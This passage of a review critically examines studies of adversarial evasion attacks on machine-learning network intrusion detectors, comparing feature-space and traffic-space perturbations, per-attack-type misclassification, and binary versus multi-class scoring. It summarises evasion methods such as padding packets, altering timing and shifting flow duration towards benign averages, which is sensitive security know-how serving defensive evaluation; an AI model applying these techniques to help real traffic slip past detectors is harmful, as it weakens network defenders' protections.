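Their example of level 3 is a denial-of-service attack with very long delays between packets. The traffic is real and the features are consistent, but the server stays up. Vitorino, Praça and Maia would call this valid but not coherent.

Levels 1 and 2 are feature-space attacks, and levels 3 and 4 are traffic-space attacks, which many papers call problem-space attacks. elShehaby and Matrawy list A2PM among the problem-space methods, but by their definitions it seems to belong at level 2, since it edits feature vectors and never produces packets.

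elShehaby and Matrawy draw the levels as nested circles and argue that a defence at one level also protects against the more realistic ones. This holds if the perturbation budget is the same at every level, because realistic changes are then a subset of unrestricted ones. But an attacker who alters traffic doesn't have to stay within a budget designed for feature vectors. As they point out, changes to traffic can alter features much more than image-style attacks allow. For example, a classifier that withstands every perturbation up to 0.05 could still fail when someone doubles the length of a flow.

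They tested undefended detectors at levels 2 and 4. At level 2, on UNSW-NB15, they used code from an earlier study that builds constraints into the attack. The Carlini-Wagner method, which uses optimisation to look for a small perturbation, succeeded on 59.7% of 4,533 flows. At level 4, they used an attack that adds a little padding to packets without knowledge of the detector. A neural network and a random forest withstood it completely. A support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary as far as possible from both, failed on 22.5% of TCP flows and 39.4% of UDP flows. A convolutional network failed on 38.4% of UDP flows but no TCP flows.

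The data, models and attacks all differed, and the level 4 attacker knew far less, so the gap between 59.7% and these lower rates does not measure the effect of realism. A fair comparison would start from the same malicious traffic and keep the classifier and the attacker's knowledge the same at every level.

### How many generated examples are impossible

Many studies do not report which constraints they applied. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini, 2025) reviewed work that used JSMA, FGSM, PGD and similar methods, and found that several papers did not explain how they preserved the links between features. Some researchers now state this limitation. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri et al., 2026) treats its unconstrained results as evidence of a weakness in the model, not as proof that every altered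 flow could exist.

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often adversarial examples break basic rules. They trained a neural network on NSL-KDD, perturbed the dataset's malicious flows with seven standard methods, and filtered the results. The filter rounds binary features to 0 or 1, then requires exactly one protocol, with a service and connection flag that can occur with it. The share of invalid examples reached 80.3% for the worst method and was lowest for the Carlini-Wagner method.

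They then tried the examples on other classifiers, with and without the filter. The table shows some of their results as percentages that they call severity, where higher values mean a more successful attack.

| Target | PGD, before → after | JSMA, before → after | Carlini-Wagner, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 48.03 → 4.27 | 41.61 → 4.27 | 39.20 → 31.39 |
| Nearest neighbours | 38.42 → 0.85 | 35.39 → 44.13 | 35.29 → 25.75 |
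| Convolutional network | 54.38 → 0.16 | 23.83 → 9.98 | 8.53 → 1.92 |

Filtering almost eliminated PGD's success but had a much smaller effect on the Carlini-Wagner attack against the random forest. JSMA's success score rose against the nearest-neighbours model, which labels a flow according to the most similar training flows. Removing examples cannot increase the number of successes, so the score appears to be a share of the examples that passed the filter. If so, the valid JSMA examples fooled that model more often than the invalid ones did.

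These results are good evidence that unconstrained PGD exaggerates the danger from PGD. They are weaker evidence that the classifiers are safe, because the filter ran only after each attack had finished, so the rules did not guide PGD's search. An attacker who knew the rules would search only among possible flows and might find examples that PGD missed. The 59.7% success rate on UNSW-NB15 came from an attack with constraints built in, so obeying such rules does not by itself make an attack fail.

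Four of the methods produced no valid examples on a convolutional network, which Grini and colleagues interpret as a sign that complex models are more robust. The same objection applies here. The result could equally mean that the methods broke the rules more often on that network, and it leaves open whether valid adversarial examples exist.

The true share of unusable examples could also be higher than 80.3%, because the published filter does not check whether the duration, byte counts and packet counts agree, and it cannot test whether an attack still works.

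### Changing packets instead of features

Traffic-space experiments avoid impossible feature vectors by altering a packet capture and then calculating the features with ordinary flow software. An influential early example is *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021), first released in 2020.

The method works in two steps. First, a neural network generates a feature vector that is close to the malicious one but likely to be classified as benign. This vector may not correspond to any possible traffic. A search program then tries different timings and extra packets, keeping all the original packets in order, and selects the version whose features are closest to the generated vector. In the main tests, the altered traffic could last up to five times as long as the original and contain up to 50% more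 packets.

Kitsune is a detector that learns to reproduce normal traffic and flags whatever it reproduces badly. In three of six attack captures, more than 97% of the malicious packets it originally detected evaded detection. For a distributed flood, 56% did. Evasion rates against six models that used CICFlowMeter's flow features ranged from 26% to 85% across a botnet capture and the flood. All these detectors separated only benign from malicious traffic, so the experiment did not measure how often one type of attack was mistaken for another.

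Han and colleagues also checked whether the attacks still worked, by replaying the original and altered traffic on simulated networks.

| Attack | Original traffic | Altered traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet scan | Found 8 devices in 0.8 s | Found 8 devices in 2.4 s |
| Port scan | Found 3 open ports in 6.6 s | Found 3 open ports in 26.9 s |
| Password guessing | Made 60 attempts in 2.8 s | Made 60 attempts in 11.3 s |
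| Distributed flood | 107 Mbps | 68 Mbps |

Han and colleagues concluded that the altered traffic kept its malicious function. This is convincing for the scans, which returned identical results. A scan that takes four times as long is still a scan, so its original label remains correct. The conclusion is less clear for the flood. They could not measure the harm to the target because they had no details of the target system, and a 36% drop in bandwidth might be enough to let a server keep running. The true label is therefore least certain for floods, the kind of attack in Vitorino and colleagues' example.

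The same study offers some support for using a perturbation budget as a rough measure of an attacker's effort. The distance between the original and target feature vectors had a correlation of 0.87 with the extra time and packets needed. But Han and colleagues calculated this correlation only from cases in which the altered traffic had covered more than 70% of that distance, so it leaves out target vectors that no available change to the traffic could approach.

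*PLAA* (2026) presents a program that learns to alter packets through rewards. It gains reward when the classifier labels the traffic "benign" and loses reward when the traffic rate moves away from that of the original attack. The rate is a reasonable measure of the harm done by a flood, but a poor one for password guessing, which can succeed at almost any speed. Keeping to the original rate also would not prevent other changes that make a login attempt fail.

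*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) compares this work with four requirements that Pierazzi and colleagues proposed for attacks on real objects. The attacker must be able to make the change, the object must keep its function, the change must survive preprocessing, and the result must look plausible.

In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) show why an attack's survival through preprocessing needs its own test. They used PANDA, an attack framework that turns 235 packets into a greyscale image with one row per packet. PANDA applies FGSM only to the part of the image that stores the times between packets, then converts the image back into packets, which is meant to ensure that the attack works on real traffic.

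The perturbed images clearly changed the detector's scores while they were in memory. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved them as packet captures and read the files back in, the scores returned almost to their original malicious values. A capture file stores times in whole microseconds and its timestamps must move forward, so saving the packets undid much of the perturbation. A success rate measured on the images in memory would have overstated how well the saved traffic evaded the detector.

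## Which attack types are misclassified, and as what

Most experiments that report results by attack type perturb feature vectors with few constraints, so many of the altered flows could never occur on a real network. Their results are better evidence of which classes a model separates poorly than of what an attacker could achieve. Defenders also need to know which wrong label each flow received, but few studies publish this.

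### Three models on ACI-IoT-2023

Raj and colleagues used 1.23 million flows of benign traffic and 11 attack types, which they grouped into reconnaissance, denial of service, brute force and spoofing. They trained three models on 80% of the flows and tested them on the other 246,283. Two were neural networks, which they call a CNN (convolutional neural network) and an LSTM (a recurrent network designed for sequences). They attacked both with full access to the models. They tested the third, a random forest, on flows perturbed to fool the CNN. None of the perturbations were designed to produce a particular label. The table gives accuracy in per cent and perturbation budgets in standard deviations.

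| Attack and budget | CNN | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.98 |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 95.5 | 85.0 | 26.8 |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 56.1 | 58.3 | 26.6 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 49.5 | 51.3 | 26.6 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 85.4 | 68.6 | 26.9 |
| PGD, 0.05 | 45.3 | 49.0 | 26.6 |
| PGD, 0.1 | 28.7 | 29.6 | 28.0 |

Raj and colleagues recommend CNNs for hostile environments, but their CNN outperformed the LSTM only at the smallest budget. It had six fully connected layers and no convolutions, so it was not really a CNN. The LSTM received all 30 features as a single time step, so it had no sequence to process. The experiment therefore compares two fairly ordinary neural networks with a forest.

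The perturbations were also unconstrained, and the features included a flow identifier and a timestamp. The researchers converted the identifier, a text string, to an arbitrary number, so a small change to that number does not correspond to anything an attacker could do. They acknowledge that FGSM and PGD produce broken packets.

At a budget of 0.01, FGSM lowered the CNN's accuracy by less than four points, but the same perturbed flows lowered the forest's by 73. This is odd for a transfer attack, because perturbations usually do most harm to the model they were made for. The forest may have been sensitive to almost any small change, whatever its direction. That would fit with Raj and colleagues also rating it unsuitable under distribution shift, which they simulated partly with random noise.

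### Losses by attack type

Raj and colleagues report that reconnaissance lost up to 78% of its F1 under adversarial attack and brute force only 0.04%, but they do not name the model or the budget behind either figure. Under FGSM at a budget of 0.1, F1 for benign traffic fell from about 0.99 to about 0.2 for both neural networks. Reconnaissance and denial of service had moderate losses, and brute force stayed relatively stable.

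The fall in F1 for benign traffic is hard to interpret because FGSM perturbed every test flow, including benign ones. Benign flows may have raised false alarms, malicious flows may have evaded detection, or both. Few attackers have a reason to make benign traffic look malicious, except perhaps to overwhelm a security team with alerts.

To support their ranking of attack types, Raj and colleagues also calculated what they call a CLEVER score for each class. The original CLEVER method estimates the smallest perturbation that would change a particular model's answer. Their version takes $N = 100$ flows from one class and averages the distances between them:

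$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \|x_i - x_j\|_2.$$

Reconnaissance classes scored below 1.5 and brute force above 8. The formula for this score involves neither the model nor any other class, so it cannot measure the distance to a decision boundary. A tight cluster far from every other class would score low despite being hard to attack, while a widely spread class that overlaps with another would score high despite being easy to confuse. The score is also identical for all three models, so it cannot support the paper's claim that reconnaissance is vulnerable "across all architectures".

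Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) give scores for each attack type in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*. They used TON_IoT, which has ten classes, and grouped the flows into windows of five, ordered by time and by source and destination address. Each window has the label of its last flow. They trained an LSTM and a GRU, a simpler kind of recurrent network, and attacked both with untargeted FGSM at a budget of 0.1 standard deviations. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 60.9% for the LSTM and from 96.2% to 51.3% for the GRU. The table shows recall in per cent.

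| Class | LSTM, no attack | LSTM, FGSM | GRU, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 85 | 71 |
| Denial of service | 92 | 88 | 87 |
| Scanning | 96 | 45 | 28 |
| Ransomware | 100 | 14 | 3 |
| Password guessing | 88 | 12 | 9 |
| Distributed denial of service | 72 | 4 | 2 |
| Man in the middle | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Injection | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-site scripting | 91 | 1 | 15 |
| Backdoor | 100 | 0 | 0 |

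The paper's text contradicts these figures in places. For the GRU, the text gives an F1 of 0.67 for backdoors and 0.14 for denial of service, but the table gives 0.00 and 0.78. Both show that the two models still classified normal traffic well but misclassified most of the distributed floods, injection, password guessing and cross-site scripting. The results for backdoors and ordinary denial of service are therefore unresolved.

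Both of these experiments let the attack change every feature. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) describes a more restricted attack, which alters only a flow's duration, the number of packets its source sends and the number of bytes it sends. The attack moves these features towards their average values in benign traffic. If $x_0$ is the original flow and $M_b$ the benign average, then on round $t$ each altered feature $f$ becomes

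$$x_t(f) = \text{Project}\left[x_0(f) + c\,t\,\|M_b - x_0\|\,\text{sign}(M_b(f) - x_0(f))\right],$$

where $c$ is a small constant and Project returns the value to its valid range. The program tries each combination of the three features in turn and stops when a surrogate answers "benign", or after about ten rounds. Attacker and defender each had half of the same dataset, so the attacker's data closely matched the target's.

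XGBoost's detection rate for distributed floods fell from 100% to 14% on Bot-IoT and from 96% to 38% on TON_IoT. On TON_IoT, the detection rate for backdoors fell from over 90% to under 10% for all four models tested. These drops are better evidence of evasion than a drop in accuracy would be, because the adversarial examples were designed to be classified as "benign" and the detection rate is the share of attacks detected.

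The changes were small in absolute terms, with average changes in duration ranging from 0.10 to 1.05 seconds on TON_IoT. Changing the duration alone was usually enough to get denial-of-service flows misclassified. The experiment did not test whether a flood still overloads its target after such a change.

### Accuracy close to the benign share

In the experiment by Raj and colleagues, the forest's accuracy barely changed as the budget grew tenfold. The forest may have been giving almost every flow the same label. The test set has 246,283 flows, of which 66,299 are benign, so a model that labelled every flow benign would have an accuracy of 0.269.

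A classifier that labelled all traffic benign would have a weighted F1 of 0.114. Its recall for benign traffic would be 1 and its precision 0.269, giving an F1 of 0.424 for that class. Every other class would have an F1 of zero, so weighting by class size gives 0.424 × 0.269.

| | Accuracy | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forest under FGSM, budget 0.01 | 0.268 | 0.116 |
| Forest under PGD, budget 0.01 | 0.269 | 0.118 |
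| Model that always answers "benign" | 0.269 | 0.114 |

The match is close, but the explanation is still an inference because Raj and colleagues do not publish a confusion matrix. Denial-of-service attacks make up 26.7% of the same test set, so a forest that labelled every flow as denial-of-service could produce similar totals, though that would be a much stranger failure.

The paper's description of its category results conflicts with the inference that the forest always predicted "benign". It reports that benign classification "essentially failed completely" and that every category except brute force fell below an F1 of 0.4. Always predicting "benign" would give an F1 of 0.42 for benign traffic and zero for brute force.

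The totals are more consistent with the "always benign" reading. If the forest had still recognised nearly all brute-force flows, with few false alarms, an accuracy of 0.268 would imply a weighted F1 of at least 0.12, whatever it did with the other classes. The published value is 0.116. If this inference is right, almost every attack evaded the forest, which is the worst outcome for a defender and can't be seen from the accuracy alone.

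The same thing may have happened in a study that reached the opposite conclusion about forests. Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi, in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, trained four models on CICIDS2017 and attacked them through a surrogate. Their forest scored the same 80.49% under FGSM and PGD at all three budgets, and they describe it as consistently robust. But about 80.3% of the flows in CICIDS2017 are benign, so a model that always predicted "benign" would score about the same.

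They then tested the forest on one day of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 traffic. It scored 72.0% both with and without perturbation, and 72.6% of that day's flows are benign, so it may have labelled nearly every flow benign. Again, this is only an inference, because the published figures do not give the forest's errors under attack for each class. If it is correct, two teams observed the same failure but described it differently, one as catastrophic and the other as robustness, because benign traffic made up 27% of one test set and 80% of the other.

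A low accuracy can also mean that a model flags nearly everything. Ennaji and colleagues attacked a two-label forest that had an accuracy of 99.25% on unperturbed traffic. Under a transfer attack, its accuracy fell to 25.5%, but it still detected 95% of attacks, and almost all of its errors were false alarms. Under another attack, based on silent probing, the forest detected only 18% of attacks. This second attack harmed detection more, even though accuracy was much higher, at 85.2%.

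Pacheco and Sun's earlier *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) has the same gap, because it reports only aggregate scores and readers can't tell how many attacks its forest missed. Pacheco and Sun ran targeted attacks involving the "normal" class on ten-class UNSW-NB15 and five-class Bot-IoT, and found the forest the most resilient model overall. On UNSW-NB15, JSMA lowered the forest's accuracy by one point and a support vector machine's by 35, while FGSM lowered them by 30 and 44. Zaro's results are clearer because he measured the share of perturbed attacks that his forest still flagged.

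For each attack class, Coutinho and colleagues calculate a miss rate, the share of that class's flows that the model labels "Normal".

### Lost labels reported as evasions

McCarthy and colleagues tried to get traffic classified as "benign", so their experiment should measure evasion directly. They trained a neural network on 25 classes from the corrected CICIDS2017 and a second network as a surrogate. They then ran JSMA on the surrogate, with settings that allowed a small change to about one feature per flow, and tested the perturbed flows on the first network. They chose these settings because the perturbed features stayed within the range of the original data, which they took as a sign that the attacks would still work.

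They report that 90.25% of the attacks evaded detection. Their counts by type are as follows.

| Attack type | Flows | Still correct after JSMA | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 types, including Hulk, port scan and FTP-Patator | 1,570 | 0 | 100% |
| Infiltration | 101 | 1 | 99% |
| Bot - Attempted | 103 | 4 | 96% |
| DDoS | 97 | 6 | 94% |
| SSH-Patator - Attempted | 91 | 26 | 71% |
| Web XSS - Attempted | 86 | 70 | 19% |
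| FTP-Patator - Attempted | 100 | 94 | 6% |

McCarthy and colleagues counted a flow as a success if it no longer had its correct label. A Hulk flow labelled "GoldenEye" therefore counts as a successful attack, although it still raises an alert. The 90% figure is an upper limit on evasion, and the true rate could be much lower.

Their confusion matrices do not resolve the matter. They report that targeted JSMA made the surrogate label most flows benign, but that the effect was less prominent on the target, which suggests that many of the target's errors mistook one attack type for another. They also describe "a clear diagonal" in both matrices for their chosen settings. The diagonal holds the correct labels and should be almost empty if 18 of 24 attack types had no correctly labelled flows left, so the matrices and the counts can hardly describe the same results.

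The overall rate has a smaller error. The rows add up to 2,148 flows, not the published total of 2,063, and the corrected rate is 90.6%.

Some of the flows counted as successes were already misclassified before the attack. The published precision and recall columns appear to be swapped. If they are, the network recognised only about 5 of 90 slowloris flows on unperturbed traffic, so the reported 100% success on slowloris mostly reflects errors it made without the attack. In total, about 187 of the 2,148 malicious flows would have been misclassified beforehand. Excluding them leaves the overall success rate at about 90% but removes nearly all the evidence about slowloris.

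The results for the rarest types are based on much less data than the counts suggest. All 91 Heartbleed flows in the test are resampled from 11 originals, so the adversarial attack may have succeeded 91 times against slight variations on the same few connections.

### Attacks with the wrong name

Maseno and colleagues also use "evasion" for any changed label and report rates of 37% for the LSTM and 47% for the GRU. Their published scores allow a rough estimate of how many attacks the models labelled normal.

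Under FGSM, the LSTM labelled an estimated 12% of malicious windows as normal, and the GRU about 8%. These estimates assume that the eight larger attack classes are equal in size. Under that assumption, the published accuracies imply that the test set has about 59 malicious windows for every 100 normal ones. The LSTM correctly labelled 85 of every 100 normal windows, and 92% of the windows it labelled normal were normal. It therefore labelled about 7 of every 59 malicious windows as normal.

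| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious windows that lost their correct label | about 79% | about 82% |
| Labelled normal (evasion) | about 12% | about 8% |
| Given the wrong attack name | about 67% | about 74% |

On these figures, the models still raised an alert for roughly nine in ten malicious windows, though usually for the wrong attack type. This estimate depends on which version of the paper's results is correct. The precision and recall given in the text for normal traffic would mean that about 39% of malicious windows evaded the LSTM and about 35% evaded the GRU.

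Untargeted FGSM would be expected to cause a high rate of cross-attack confusion, so that rate does not show that an attacker who aimed for "normal" would fail. The restricted attack on three features aimed for the benign class, and it got most distributed floods past XGBoost on the same dataset.

Maseno and colleagues write that the models mislabeled many perturbed flows from other classes as "man in the middle", an attack in which someone secretly relays traffic between two machines. Their table supports this. The LSTM labeled a few man-in-the-middle windows correctly, but its precision for the class rounds to 0.00, so fewer than one in 200 of its uses of the label were correct. A security team would have received many alerts about an attack that was rarely happening.

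Retraining a detector can change which classes it confuses, so a table of likely confusions for one version may be wrong for the next. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (2026) reports confusion matrices for three neural networks before and after adversarial training, which adds perturbed examples to the training data. After retraining, two of the networks labelled every port scan as a TCP flood. One of those two had labelled about half of the malicious uploads as SQL injection before retraining, and labelled more than half as password attacks afterward. The third network's matrices hardly changed.

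### Rare classes

Raj and colleagues conclude that the rarest attack types, already hard to detect, became undetectable under adversarial attack. Their evidence is thin because the test set contains only one flow of ARP spoofing (an attack that redirects traffic on a local network) and 142 UDP floods.

Both neural networks found the single ARP flow, but they also labeled many flows of other types as ARP. With no adversarial attack, the F1 for this class was 0.041 for the CNN and 0.095 for the LSTM. Because there was only one ARP flow, any F1 above zero means that the network found it, and these values mean that the CNN used the label about 48 times and the LSTM about 20 times. The heavy class weights and oversampling that Raj and colleagues used are a likely cause. The forest missed the ARP flow.

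UDP floods are a rare class, and the neural networks classified them poorly even before any attack, with F1 scores of 0.34 and 0.52. The forest initially scored 0.97 but lost nearly all of that at the smallest attack budget.

The GRU of Maseno and colleagues shows how accuracy can hide losses in the smaller classes. The table gives its scores under FGSM.

| Budget | Accuracy | Macro-averaged F1 |
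|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

At a perturbation budget of 0.03, the model's accuracy was still 78%, but its macro-averaged F1 had fallen by more than half from 0.86 on unperturbed data. The large normal class kept accuracy up even though the model failed on most of the attack classes.

Rarity is only part of the explanation. "Man in the middle" was the only class that both models had barely learned, with a recall of 12% to 14% before the attack. According to the published table, backdoors and ransomware had perfect recall on unperturbed traffic but almost none after the attack, so a class can be easy to learn and still lie close to a decision boundary.

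### Patterns across the studies

No attack type is consistently robust or weak. The table compares the three studies that report results for similar attack types. For McCarthy and colleagues and Maseno and colleagues, the figures show how many flows or windows kept their correct label.

| Attack type | Raj and colleagues | McCarthy and colleagues | Maseno and colleagues, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Up to 78% of F1 lost | 0 of 94 | 45% |
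| Denial of service | Moderate losses in neural networks | 0 of 85 (Hulk) | 88% |
| Distributed floods | No separate class | 6 of 97 | 4% |
| Password guessing | As little as 0.04% of F1 lost | 0 of 82 (FTP), 0 of 89 (SSH) | 12% |

Password guessing was the most stable category for Raj and colleagues, but classifiers in the other two studies lost nearly all their performance on it. Scanning was among the weakest categories for Raj and colleagues, yet it was more stable than most other attacks for Maseno and colleagues. The neural networks of Raj and colleagues also lost most of their F1 on benign traffic, which was among the most stable classes for Maseno and colleagues.

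The label sets may explain some of this. ACI-IoT-2023 has four reconnaissance classes, so a perturbed port scan could be mistaken for any of three similar classes, but it has only one brute-force class, dictionary attacks. TON_IoT has only one scanning class, but its password guessing could be mistaken for injection or cross-site scripting, which can also target web services. Its two denial-of-service classes are also similar, and the classifier may have given samples of both the same label. Raj and colleagues could test part of this explanation by merging their four reconnaissance classes and rescoring the same predictions. If this recovered most of the lost F1, the scans were mainly being confused with one another.

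Within each study, losses differ greatly between attack types, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Classifiers did badly on distributed floods in all three experiments that reported them separately, although the datasets, models and attacks differed. The type of error also varied. The attack on three features made the floods look benign, while many of the floods in the experiment by Maseno and colleagues probably still raised an alert as another attack type.

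## Binary and multi-class evaluations compared

A study that compares "binary" with "multi-class" robustness may be comparing any two of these designs:

- a model trained on two labels, benign and malicious;
- a model trained on many labels and scored on exact labels, so that a flood named as a port scan counts as an error;
- a model trained on many labels under collapsed scoring, so that a flood named as a port scan counts as correct.

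A multi-class model's predictions can be scored on their exact labels or after collapsing the labels to benign and attack. A binary model is a separate model with its own decision boundaries. Comparing its score with a multi-class model's exact-label score involves both a different model and a different definition of an error, so the comparison cannot show which caused the difference.

The training labels also affect what a neural network learns. *Are Existing Out-Of-Distribution Techniques Suitable for Network Intrusion Detection?* (2023) tests detectors that use a neural network's internal features to flag traffic unlike the training data. These detectors generally recognised more unfamiliar attacks when the network had been trained on attack types rather than on only two labels. Merging the attack types into one label before training may therefore lose internal features that merging them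 afterwards would keep.

### Two models with the same robust accuracy

Suppose two many-label models, A and B, each classify 1,000 perturbed malicious flows. A two-label model, C, classifies the same flows.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C (two labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct attack name | 600 | 600 | |
| Wrong attack name | 0 | 380 | |
| Malicious, no name given | | | 800 |
| Benign | 400 | 20 | 200 |
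| Score on exact labels | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Score on collapsed labels | 60% | 98% | 80% |

On exact labels, A and B are equally robust and C is more robust than both. Under collapsed scoring, B is well ahead of C, and C is ahead of A. Researchers who compared C's 80% with B's exact-label score of 60% would conclude that two labels are safer, although C misses ten times as many attacks as B.

Collapsed scoring cannot measure false alarms when the test set contains only attacks. A model that flagged every flow as some kind of attack would score 100% on these 1,000 flows, and precision is always 1. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) avoids this problem by testing 15,000 perturbed attack flows together with 15,000 unperturbed benign ones and reporting the false-alarm rate at every budget.

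*A dataset-centric review of IoT and IIoT intrusion detection* argues that merging attack types into one class hides poor detection of the rare ones. If 990 of 1,000 attack flows were floods and 10 were data theft, a model that missed only the thefts would still detect 99% of the attacks. Researchers can avoid this problem and still use binary models, because the test flows keep their original attack names and a study can report how many flows of each type the model missed.

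### Adding a cost matrix

A cost matrix replaces the single relative cost $c$ of a wrong name with a separate value for each pair of classes. *Results of the KDD'99 Classifier Learning Contest* (Elkan, 1999) gives one for five classes of network traffic. This is the part for scans (called probes in the contest) and floods (called denial of service).

| True class | Labelled benign | Labelled scan | Labelled flood |
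|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Flood | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Labeling a scan as a flood carries twice the penalty of missing it, while labeling a flood as a scan carries half the penalty of missing it. Elkan gives no reason for these values. They would suit a team that ignores most scans but acts immediately on a flood alert.

Suppose that models A and B make the same proportions of errors on scans and floods, and that whenever B misnames an attack, it labels a scan as a flood or a flood as a scan. The total costs are as follows.

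| Test flows | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scans | 400 | 780 |
| 1,000 floods | 800 | 420 |
| 500 of each | 600 | 600 |

Which model is better depends on the attacks in the test set. In general, B is better than A if identifying an attack as the wrong type is less harmful than missing it, and worse if it is more harmful.

The KDD Cup 1999 contest had no adversary, and confusing one type of attack with another hardly affected the winning entry's score. The entry's total penalty was 72,500 over 311,029 connections. About 96% of that came from labelling attacks as normal and only 3% from giving them the wrong attack name. Remote-to-local attacks, in which someone gains access to a machine from outside, accounted for 80% of the total. The winner labelled 14,527 of 16,189 such attacks normal, at a penalty of 4 each. Counting any attack label as correct for an attack would have raised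 its accuracy on malicious traffic only from 91.1% to 91.8%.

Research on image classifiers applies the same idea to adversarial attacks. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) assigns a cost to each pair of true and wrong classes, and that cost is zero for misclassifications that an attacker has no reason to cause. Collapsed scoring amounts to assigning zero cost whenever one attack type is misclassified as another.

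*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) adds up the costs of all the wrong labels that its robustness guarantee cannot rule out. If a scan could be misclassified as either benign or a flood, its cost under the matrix above would be 1 + 2 = 3, although a single perturbed flow receives only one label. These totals are therefore not comparable with the costs of errors that an attack actually caused.

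### Four tree-based models on IoT-23 and Bot-IoT

In their 2023 work on connected devices, Vitorino and colleagues attacked both two-label and many-label models. They used the Bot-IoT subset described earlier and two captures from IoT-23, with 1,031,893 flows in four classes:

- 539,587 flows from a scan across many machines;
- 471,198 benign flows;
- 14,394 flows from distributed floods;
- 6,714 flows of command-and-control traffic, through which an attacker directs infected devices.

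A random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM were trained on both the binary and multi-class tasks. An isolation forest, which flags flows that random splits quickly separate from the rest, was tested only on the binary task because it cannot identify attack types. Each model's settings were chosen by five-fold cross-validation on macro-averaged F1.

Vitorino and colleagues used A2PM to perturb every malicious flow in the test set, with up to 30 attempts per flow. A2PM keeps each changed value within the range recorded for the flow's class. They ran it twice in the multi-class evaluation, once to produce any wrong label and once to produce "benign". The binary evaluation needed only one run because "benign" is the only wrong label for a malicious flow.

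The accuracy calculation excludes benign flows. They make up 46% of IoT-23, so a model that missed every attack could otherwise have scored 46%. Accuracy here is therefore the share of malicious flows that kept their correct label. The table gives it as a percentage for models with ordinary training.

| Dataset and model | Two labels | Many labels, attack aimed at "benign" | Many labels, any wrong label |
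|---|---|---|---|
| IoT-23, LightGBM | at least 68.35 | 57.78 | 32.11 |
| Bot-IoT, random forest | above 34.31 | 87.50 | about 65 |
| Bot-IoT, XGBoost | above 34.31 | 97.14 | about 65 |

The binary entries are limits taken from the weakest models. XGBoost had the lowest binary score on IoT-23, 68.35%. On Bot-IoT, LightGBM fell to 26.04%, and the isolation forest, which was already below 85% before the attack, fell to 34.31%.

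LightGBM was less robust on IoT-23 as a multi-class classifier than as a binary one. Up to 31.65% of malicious flows evaded the binary model, while 42.22% evaded the multi-class model. LightGBM's 26.04% in binary classification and XGBoost's 97.14% in multi-class classification do not show that naming attacks makes a detector more robust, because the two results come from different algorithms.

Vitorino and colleagues conclude that the benign class was harder to reach in multi-class detection. This refers to the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks on multi-class models, not to an advantage over binary models. A targeted attack can be expected to succeed less often because it must produce the label "benign", while an untargeted attack can succeed with any wrong label, including "benign".

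The perturbations may also have differed between the tasks. A2PM changes a feature by a fraction of its class's range. If the two-label run used one range for all malicious traffic, that range was at least as wide as the range for any single attack type. For example, if the mean gap between packets runs from 0 to 2 seconds in floods and from 0 to 20 seconds in scans, a single change to a flood would be 0.2 to 0.6 seconds with separate classes and 2 to 6 seconds with merged ones. A two-label model could therefore look weaker only because the changes were larger.

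These overall scores are also a poor measure of performance on the smaller classes. Scans make up 96% of the malicious flows in the IoT-23 captures, so most of LightGBM's losses must have been scans. Floods make up 86% of the malicious flows in Bot-IoT.

Robust accuracies measured with different limits on the number of attack attempts are not directly comparable. *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) also uses A2PM but targets only the "benign" class and stops after 15 attempts, on the grounds that more requests to a server might alert its operators. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed on 54% of flows and 30 attempts on 79%. The real numbers would differ because attempts build on one another.

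### The same models after adversarial training

Vitorino and colleagues then copied each malicious training flow and used A2PM to perturb the copy once. They added these copies to the training data, which doubled the number of malicious examples, and retrained every model. They attacked the retrained models in the same way as before.

After retraining, the three supervised models stayed above 97% accuracy on Bot-IoT with two labels. The isolation forest kept 99.98% on IoT-23 throughout the attack. With many labels, the random forest kept 99.97% under the targeted attack on IoT-23 and 99.98% on Bot-IoT. Retraining therefore removed most of the large difference between the random forest's binary and multi-class results, so a ranking based on ordinary training may not hold for retrained models.

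A2PM supplied both the extra training examples and the test attack, so these scores may not extend to other attacks. The scores also exclude benign flows, so a model that flagged all traffic would score 100%. The isolation forest's 99.98% is therefore hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate.

### Why subtraction does not give the confusion rate

For LightGBM on IoT-23, the untargeted attack caused errors on 67.89% of malicious flows and the targeted attack on 42.22%. The difference of 25.67 percentage points is not the cross-attack confusion rate, because many flows could have been mislabeled either as benign or as another attack class.

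Suppose a search that tries every allowed perturbation finds the following among 100 malicious flows.

| Wrong labels within reach | Flows |
|---|---|
| Only "benign" | 20 |
| "Benign" and another attack name | 30 |
| Only another attack name | 10 |
| None | 40 |

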